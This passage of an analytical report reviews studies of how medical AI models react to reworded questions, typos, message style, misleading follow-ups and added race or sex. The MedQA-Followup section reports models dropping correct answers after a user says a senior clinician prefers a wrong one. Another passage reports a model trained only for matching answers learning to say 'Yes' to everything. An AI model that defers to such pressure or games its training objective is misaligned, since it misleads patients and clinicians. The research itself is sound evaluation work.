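Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a broader claim that would undercut the whole argument. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, worked examples, temperature and irrelevant additions such as random strings. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

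Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness was 81% to 94%. If errors had been spread randomly across versions, robustness would have been only 33% to 54%. The researchers conclude that models become robust mainly by mastering a task, and that the different kinds of change act as interchangeable sources of noise.

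If they are right, a model may fail on reworded questions just because the subject is hard for it. There would also be no consistent gap between paraphrases and typos to interpret.

The link between accuracy and stability is convincing as a general tendency, but it may exist partly because instability lowers accuracy. A model that gives two different answers to a question can be right at most once. There are also large exceptions. Two versions of the open model gpt-oss were within one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, yet the larger one was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The chest X-ray study on entropy describes a model with 78.7% accuracy that changed 74% of its answers when questions were paraphrased.

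The claim that all kinds of change have the same effect is harder to accept. Two of the changes Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe, random strings and the use of tabs instead of spaces, are not typos, and Brittlebench found large differences between typos and paraphrases. Research on chest X-rays shows that the kind of paraphrase can also matter a great deal.

### Stable answers that ignore the X-ray

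*PSF-Med*, by Sadanandan and Behzadan, pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 paraphrases written by GPT-4. GPT-5-mini kept a paraphrase only if it judged that the original and the paraphrase would have the same answer for every possible X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs.

The table shows the share of individual paraphrases that changed the answer, with accuracy in brackets where the paper gives it.

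| Model | US | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% (88.3%) | 13.1% (59.0%) | 12.7% (57.2%) |
| The same, fine-tuned in five layers | 4.2% (89.9%) | 7.5% (82.1%) | 8.5% (74.7%) |
| The same, fine-tuned in all layers | 3.3% (84.3%) | 10.3% (40.0%) | 5.8% (53.5%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% (76.7%) | 17.8% (55.3%) | 12.4% (57.6%) |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | |

Different models mostly changed their answers on different questions, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between models. This supports premise 1, because if many paraphrases had changed the meaning, competent models should have changed their answers on the same questions.

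Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", caused the fewest flips (6–8%). Changing the sentence structure caused 10–15%. The rate was highest (25–35%) for paraphrases that Sadanandan and Behzadan call negation-adjacent, which change "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" They say these keep the meaning, but GPT-5-mini rejected 93% of the paraphrases built on negation, and an appendix still lists 16,714 of them in the filtered set. Any that changed the meaning would inflate the flip rate.

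The models handled new medical terms well but had trouble with changes in how the question was framed. If they had learned the facts only in familiar vocabulary, new terms should have caused the most trouble. The pattern suggests instead that some phrasings raise a model's threshold for answering yes. A radiologist might also want stronger grounds to confirm "evidence of" a mass than to agree that one could be there.

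### A feature linked to framing

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for the cause inside MedGemma-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of separate features. In 158 clear flips, they found one feature, number 3818 in layer 17 of 34, that often changed greatly between the two wordings. Cancelling this change restored an average of 45% of the lost margin between yes and no, and fully reversed 23 of the flips.

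Switching the feature off for all questions lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength had no significant effect. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" lowered the flip rate to 12.4%, and the two methods together lowered it to 9.2%.

The feature clearly has some influence, but it is unclear what it represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal language and reports that it barely activates for "Does this show X?" The same researchers' fine-tuning paper reports that it activates strongly for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that it separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Both descriptions are based on a small number of prompts.

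Fine-tuning worked better than switching the feature off, but the researchers had to reward correct answers as well as matching ones. When they trained MedGemma-4B only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to say "Yes" to everything, which made its answers perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance. They had chosen to train layers 15 to 19 because of feature 3818, but in a later comparison, training layers 0 to 10 steadied the margins slightly more. The layers where a fault shows up are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train.

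A model can also give stable answers to reworded questions by ignoring the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan took 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present on an X-ray and replaced each X-ray with a blank image, then with another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Flip rate under paraphrase | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
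| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B gave the steadiest answers of the three models and relied least on the X-ray. It was also the most accurate on questions with verified answers, at 74.8%, probably because its default guesses match how common the findings are. The researchers describe a trade-off between stability and use of the image, but three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent doesn't fit it. In a separate sample of 200 images, the model's attention to the diseased area was lower when its answer flipped than when it held steady, which suggests that stability goes with more use of the image.

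The pathology model SlideChat is a similar case. Of four models, it changed its answers least when questions were paraphrased, but it scored almost as well without the slides as with them. Without the slides, the language model that SlideChat was built from scored 43.5%, close to the 40.7% it would have got by always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat scored about 31 points higher than that language model, also without the slides. Zhang and colleagues traced this gain to patterns in SlideChat's training questions. Paraphrasing did not reveal that the model relied on these patterns.

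### Newer models on the same test

SAIL Lab, Sadanandan and Behzadan's group at the University of New Haven, keeps a public leaderboard for PSF-Med, last updated in August 2026. On the 500 hardest questions from each country, Kimi K3 changed its answer for 5.7% of paraphrases, Claude Opus 5 for 8.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 9.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 11.1%. Claude Opus 5 did no better with thinking enabled, changing its answer for 9.5%. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, these rates overstate how often the models would change their answers on ordinary ones.

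The leaderboard excludes results from models that said "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions in a set. Two models had flip rates of 0.8% because they almost always said "yes". The leaderboard doesn't report accuracy, which can matter just as much. GPT-5-mini came second on the hardest questions, with a flip rate of 5.9%. Yet in the paper, it answered only 5.6% of the hardest Spanish questions correctly, when guessing would get about half right, so it must have given the same wrong answer very consistently.

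### When the correct answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for pattern matching in another way. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In one question, about a newborn whose foot turns inward, the original answer is "Reassurance", because the condition usually resolves without treatment.

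Six models reasoned step by step through both versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 26 to 37 points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would have done equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest models match familiar answer patterns.

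The test described in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) removed the phrase that a model might recognise as the answer, but left the wording of the questions unchanged. Bedi, interviewed for the article, nevertheless compared the models to a student who "aces practice tests but fails when the questions are worded differently". A paraphrase test changes the phrases that lead to the answer, and a model could depend on those phrases without depending on the wording of the answer, or the reverse.

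The new task is also harder in itself, because a model has to reject every alternative to choose "None of the other answers", whereas in the original it only has to find the best one. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and pick the least incorrect, a strategy that would fail here even if the model had the medical knowledge. Tam, Wu and colleagues found drops of 30% to 50% in 28 models on MMLU when "None of the above" was correct, and they draw parallels with human test-takers (*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, 2025). The drop was much smaller in mathematics (14.6%), where a model can work out the answer and find that it isn't listed.

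Offering the option also disrupts answers when the correct one is still available. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) added it to clinical image questions alongside the correct answer, and MedGemma-4B then missed 270 of the 1,129 questions it had first got right. When the option replaced the correct answer, the model missed 881 of 1,021. This much larger loss shows that removing the correct answer matters, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it but tended not to reject every other option.

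The test by Bedi and colleagues is therefore moderate evidence that the older models relied on recognising a plausible answer. The two models built for reasoning lost far less accuracy than the others, so this weakness may be smaller in newer models. The test provides almost no evidence about sensitivity to paraphrase.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive study would need unpublished clinical questions and matched questions from existing benchmarks. Clinicians would write the paraphrases and confirm that the answers still hold, and other clinicians would answer every version. Each question would also have a misspelled version, matched to the paraphrase on perplexity. Because small margins and flips are linked by construction, researchers would measure each model's margin on one set of paraphrases and test whether it predicts flips on the rest.

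The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| The paraphrases changed the questions | Clinicians' answers change too, and strong models fail on the same paraphrases. |
| Exact copies in the training data | Accuracy falls on published questions but hardly at all on new ones. |
| Weak knowledge | Failures cluster where margins are small, gains roughly equal losses, and typos affect the same questions. |
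| A change in caution | Yes-or-no answers shift in one direction, but the effect disappears when the model chooses between two diagnoses. |
| Dependence on familiar wording | Accuracy falls even on new questions that the model answers confidently, and matched typos do less harm. |

More than one explanation could be true of the same model, so the size of each effect would matter as much as whether it exists. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, detecting a 3-point gap four times out of five takes about 900 questions. Writing that many new ones would be expensive.

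An easier first step would be to add typos to the RetiJev pilot. The model trained on standard notes is known to depend on familiar wording, while an otherwise identical model also trained on paraphrases mostly does not. If the paraphrase–typo gap is a sound test of shallow generalisation, it should be large and positive for the first model and close to zero for the second. If typos harmed the first model as much as new wording did, the test would have failed to detect a known dependence on familiar wording.

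## What does the comparison imply for patients and clinicians?

Almost no patients phrase questions the way exams do, but most health searches contain no typos. The practical harm from paraphrasing or misspelling therefore depends on how often it occurs as well as how much it lowers accuracy.

### How often patients make typos

Suppose that typos lower a model's accuracy by 6 points on the questions that contain them, and that patients' wording lowers it by 1 point across all questions. If 14% of questions contain typos, then typos lower overall accuracy by 0.14 × 6 = 0.84 points. That is slightly less than the 1 point lost to patients' wording, even though typos have six times the effect on the questions that contain them. Typos would have the larger overall effect if more than a sixth of questions (about 17%) contained them.

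The two drops are invented, though both are within the range of the medical results. The sum is also correct only if the 6-point drop applies to typos as light as real users' and the two losses are additive.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the 14% figure to *A Frequency-based Technique to Improve the Spelling Suggestion Rank in Medical Queries* (Crowell, Zeng and colleagues, 2004), a paper about helping spell checkers suggest the right medical word. The figure predates smartphones and chatbots, and it describes searches rather than messages.

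*Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries Originating From Personal Computers* found a similar figure in a larger count. It used a dictionary to check searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's website between 2011 and 2013. About 12% contained a misspelling, with almost no difference between computers and mobile devices. The share was 31% when each distinct search counted only once, because people repeat correctly spelled searches much more often. The 12% figure is better for estimating overall harm, since a common search should count every time someone makes it.

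Full questions to a health service contain more errors, but it is unclear how many more. Singh (2026), in *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems*, reports errors in 61.5% of 104 questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. This figure is probably much too high, because many of the words that Singh's program flagged may have been abbreviations or unusual names. An assessor had written a clean version of each question, and 82% of the flagged words had no close match in that version. Only about 30 flagged words did, and they can't have appeared in more than 29% of the questions.

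The table shows what each figure would imply if typos still cost 6 points. The loss from rewording stays at 1 point throughout.

| Text | Share with a typo | Overall loss from typos |
|---|---|---|
| Health searches, the 2004 figure | 14% | 0.8 points |
| Mayo Clinic searches, counting repeats | 12% | 0.7 points |
| Full patient questions, all flagged words | 61.5% | 3.7 points |
| Full patient questions, close matches only | at most 29% | at most 1.7 points |
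| Searches suggested by Google's autocomplete | about 2% | 0.1 points |

Whether typos or rewording reduces accuracy more overall depends on what people are typing into. A search box that completes words as people type prevents most typos, while a chatbot that takes free text may not.

The Mayo Clinic searches averaged about three words, so if 12% contained a misspelling, roughly 4% of the words were misspelled. At that rate, a 30-word message to a chatbot would have about a 70% chance of containing a typo. But in the LANTERN tests on general questions, misspelling 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so misspelling 4% might lower it by only about 0.6 points.

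That estimate wrongly assumes that people misspell words at random. According to *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, earlier research found that patients misspell medical words significantly more often than clinicians do. The paper's own examples from an online community include "byopsi" and "methastasis", which look like attempts to spell by ear. A single typo in a clinical term lowered the performance of the system for querying cancer trials by 5.9 points, so errors like these could do harm far out of proportion to their number.

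For clinicians, typos in clinical terms may well be a bigger problem than rewording. Their vocabulary is closer to that of an exam than patients' is, so rewording should affect them less, and the same cancer-trial system performed no worse when they used brand names or disease abbreviations. But their messages are full of drug names, which are easy to mistype. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* warns that a misspelled drug name in a medical record could delay a necessary treatment while staff work out what the writer meant.

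### When the style of a message changes the advice

Exam accuracy doesn't show whether a patient will get the right advice about seeking care. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested this at MIT with 61 cancer cases, each including a patient's message, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each text in nine ways:

- swapping the patient's gender, or removing signs of it
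- adding hedges such as "I think" and "maybe"
- adding colourful language such as "Oh god" and "really"
- replacing full stops with exclamation marks
- adding typos or extra spaces
- putting everything in lower case or in capitals

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each version three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have something further done, such as a test.

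The paper's best-known result, a 7–9% shift in advice about managing at home, measures how often the advice changed in either direction, beyond the changes that occurred when the models answered the original message again. It is easily misread as a 7–9% rise in advice to stay at home. Switches towards managing at home rose by about 5 points, and those that were wrong by the standard of clinicians' own answers rose by about 4.

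The table gives five of the nine changes, in percentage points above the level for repeated runs.

| Change | Advice on managing at home changed | Switched to managing at home | Switched wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedged language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

(The last column covers only the cases that had a reliable clinician's answer, which is why it can exceed the one before it.)

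Colourful language led to over three times as many wrong switches as typos did, even though the typos were fairly heavy, affecting four of the 30 words in the paper's example message about a rash. This seems to support the view that wording matters more than spelling, but the comparison does not separate wording from meaning. Colourful language adds emotion, and "I think I've developed a rash" is less certain than "I've developed a rash", so neither change is strictly a paraphrase. Llama 3 8B also wrote both versions, and a model that small may have changed more than the researchers asked for, although they checked its output by hand.

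The oddest result is that putting questions in lower case caused more wrong switches than typos or hedging did, even though it changes neither the wording nor the spelling. The models were evidently affected by more than unfamiliar words.

Women fared worse than men. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. With most of the changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women against seeing a clinician. Their advice about managing at home varied more for men, but they more often wrongly told women to manage at home. When the researchers removed explicit signs of gender and each model guessed the patient's gender from the remaining text, there were similar gaps between the patients it guessed were men and those it guessed were women.

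Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presented either as written cases or as conversations. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, exclamation marks by 5.2 to 7.6, and lower case by 6.3 to 7.7. Similar losses from such different changes suggest that part of the loss came from something all the altered versions shared, such as how the researchers processed them. This test left out the colourful and hedged versions, so it can't show whether wording mattered more than typos. All four models are several generations old.

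### Why average accuracy can mislead

In the tests on patients' messages, wrong advice to stay at home became more common, but overall accuracy stayed the same because other errors became less common.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 messages, half of them from people who need to see a clinician. With the original wording, it wrongly tells 50 people to stay at home and wrongly sends another 50 to a clinic. With new wording, it wrongly tells 90 to stay at home and wrongly sends 10 to a clinic. Its accuracy is 90% both times. But if missing someone who needs care does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, and we count each unnecessary visit as one unit of harm, the total rises from 550 units to 910.

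The same problem affects the paraphrase–typo gap. If paraphrases lead a model to recommend too little care and typos lead it to recommend too much, the two could lower accuracy equally and leave a gap of zero, although the paraphrases would be far more dangerous. A clinic should therefore calculate the gap separately for missed care and for unnecessary care.

The direction of the errors also varies between studies. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi added a patient's race and sex to MedQA questions. They could classify the direction of 68 of MedGemma 27B's changed answers, and 47 of those moved towards more aggressive care. In the MIT study, the changes moved advice towards less care. Deployers therefore can't assume that an unstable model will err on the side of caution.

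### What patients leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports an Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. This difference of about 60 points is many times larger than the accuracy drops from paraphrases or typos. Wording can explain only part of the difference, because participants also left out relevant details and did not always act on correct suggestions.

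Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues describe the participants' messages as very similar, but similar messages are not necessarily paraphrases. The classic warning sign of this bleed is a severe headache that starts suddenly. "I suddenly got the worst headache of my life" and "I've got a terrible headache" sound alike, but only the first mentions a sudden start, so a doctor could reasonably respond to them differently.

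With only one pair of messages, the difference in replies could also be due to chance. To show that rewording caused it, researchers would have to confirm that both messages contained the same clinical facts and send each one many times. The case is better evidence that a chatbot needs to find out how a headache began than that it depends on familiar wording.

### Misleading information does far more damage

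Typos and rewording seem to do little harm compared with misleading information that arrives later in a conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* introduced MedQA-Followup, in which five models answered 1,273 MedQA questions and then received a follow-up message. Some messages asked the model to double-check. Others said that a senior clinician favoured a wrong answer, or supplied a passage supporting the second most likely option, presented as coming from a medical knowledge base. The table shows accuracy after each type of message.

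| Model | Original | Asked to double-check | Senior clinician favours a wrong answer | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 81.5% | 54.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.4% | 32.9% | 24.4% |

A neutral request to double-check made little difference to any model except Claude, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the losses. Timing mattered too. When a similar suggestion of a wrong answer came in the first message, Claude Sonnet 4 lost only about 2 points on average and GPT-4.1 lost less than half a point. A single-message test would have missed most of the losses.

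The misleading passage lowered GPT-4.1's score by 44.7 points. By the same calculation as before, if such passages appeared in just over 2% of conversations, they would do as much overall damage as a 1-point loss on every question. Real users could easily paste in an article that fits the wrong diagnosis, or a search tool could retrieve one. But the researchers had GPT-4.1 write the passages to favour a particular wrong answer, and material that misleads by accident would probably be less persuasive. These models also date from spring 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

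Adding a patient's race and sex can also change answers, although the evidence is less secure. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi gave six models 150 MedQA questions, repeating each question with six versions of an added sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer differed from the original answer in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The researchers say that exam benchmarks don't show whether an explanation would survive "a clinically equivalent rephrasing", but they did not test rephrasing.

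The 20.3% probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The tested models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even if the question had stayed the same, and the paper doesn't subtract a rate of change for repeated runs of the original question. Some of the added sentences also contradicted the case, such as one that introduced a 45-year-old white man at the start of a question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision.

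The same study tested whether models could identify which facts an answer depended on. Each model had to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a different option became correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, MedGemma 27B changed a question about the starting dose of heparin by doubling the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The task may have been unfair, because the researchers always chose the first alternative option as the target, and there may be no small change that makes that option correct. It is still a useful complement to a paraphrase test, because a safe model should keep its answer when only the wording changes but revise it when a relevant fact changes, such as the patient's weight.

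### Testing with patients' own messages

Anyone deploying a medical model would benefit most from testing it on messages from the people who will use it. Gourabathina told MIT News that models are often trained and tested on exam questions but then used for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

A deployer could use the National Library of Medicine questions to measure the effects of typos and wording separately, because each question has a patient's original message and an assessor's clean version. The clean version changes both spelling and wording, so the deployer would need to add a third version that corrects only the spelling. Comparing a model's performance on the original and corrected messages would show the effect of real typos, and comparing its performance on the corrected and clean versions would show the effect of patients' wording. A hundred questions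 are too few to detect a gap of a few points, but a health service could run the same test on a larger sample of its own messages.

Clinicians should judge at least some of the answers. In *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2024) had eight open models answer patients' questions and five rewordings of each. A doctor and two medical students rated most of the models' answers, and their ratings had little relation to the automatic quality scores.

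Purkayastha and colleagues recommend repeating such tests whenever the model, its instructions, its search system or its settings change. If the tests show that the model's answers depend on wording, a deployer that trains its own model can add paraphrases to the training data, as RetiJev's developers did.

These studies show why exam scores are an incomplete guide, but none of them followed patients to see whether better testing prevented harm.

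### Correcting spelling without changing the drug

Correcting a patient's spelling helps search software find the right information. Singh searched 1,935 medical answer passages with patients' original questions and again with corrected ones. Each search scored 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so a search that put a relevant passage first scored 1. Correcting the questions raised the average score from 0.633 to 0.687.

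This probably overstates the benefit for a modern chatbot. The search software matched exact words, so a misspelled word contributed nothing, but language models can often work out what the writer meant. Singh did not test whether correction improved a model's answers.

Spelling correction can also introduce errors. The standard method replaced each unknown word with the closest known one, up to two edits away, and in one case turned "son" into "do". In a sample of its changes, about 16% altered words that were already right. A more cautious method allowed only one edit and required the replacement to appear at least five times in the passages. It achieved about five-sixths of the improvement with half as many changes, and 9% of its changes were unnecessary.

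Drug names need the most care. One patient wrote "hydrslazine" for hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, and the program corrected it. But hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, differs by only three letters. Singh recommends a list of confusable terms that software must never swap, including "hypertension" and "hypotension". No such swap happened in the test, but 103 questions are too few to show that the risk is small.

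A safer design would ask the user to confirm an uncertain drug name instead of correcting it automatically. An optional suggestion may not be enough. In *Patients With Cancer Searching for Cancer- or Health-Specific Web-Based Information*, 11 of 21 patients made spelling or grammatical errors in their searches. Most of them did not change their search terms, and they did not use Google's "did you mean" link to fix the errors. A chatbot could instead withhold dosing advice until the user confirms the drug.

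### Comparing answers to several rewordings

A system can reword a patient's question several times and check whether the model's answers agree. Joshi and colleagues suggested that combining the answers could improve accuracy, but did not test this. Faghih and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large gain, since one small model's most common answers across paraphrases were no more accurate than its answers to the original questions.

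Disagreement between answers is more promising as a warning. In the chest X-ray study on entropy, setting aside the questions on which the model was least certain cut its error rate by more than half. That study measured uncertainty from a single answer rather than from several rewordings, but the two methods would probably flag many of the same questions. A system could send a question to a clinician when rewording it changes the answer. It would still miss any error that the model repeats every time, and each extra rewording adds cost and delay.

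The rewordings themselves need checking. Diekmann and colleagues found that models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often lost critical information when rewriting patients' questions, so they used one with 70 billion. Even the larger model reworded a question about taking pyridoxine (vitamin B6) during pregnancy as both "Are pyridoxine tablets safe to use while pregnant?" and "Do pyridoxine tablets have any restrictions for pregnant women?" A model that treats the tablets as safe without restrictions should answer yes to the first and no to the second, so software that compares only the first word of each answer would report a false contradiction.

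It is better to compare the advice in the answers: whether to seek care, how soon, and which drug and dose to take. Similarity scores for whole answers can be high even when only one answer says "don't". In the same study, the answers to different rewordings scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 on one common similarity measure, which doesn't show whether they gave the same advice.

### Asking for missing details

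Clarifying questions can draw out information a patient has left out, which correcting the spelling or rewording the message cannot. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, deleting words did more damage than typos, and *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) advises users to give models a complete history, examination findings and test results. Asking the two people with a suspected brain haemorrhage "Did the headache start suddenly?" would have made the difference between their messages matter much less.

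Asking questions doesn't necessarily make a model robust to how patients write. In one of the MIT conversation tests, a model playing the doctor asked a series of questions before giving a diagnosis. Typos still lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 7.0 when the model received a written case. The model playing the patient answered from a complete case description, whereas a real patient may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

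Longer conversations also give users more chances to mislead the model. A chatbot should therefore ask about specific facts, such as when a symptom began or what is printed on a medicine's label, rather than invite the patient to suggest a diagnosis. Deployers could test this by removing one important detail from a reworded message and checking whether the model asks for it before advising the patient to stay at home.
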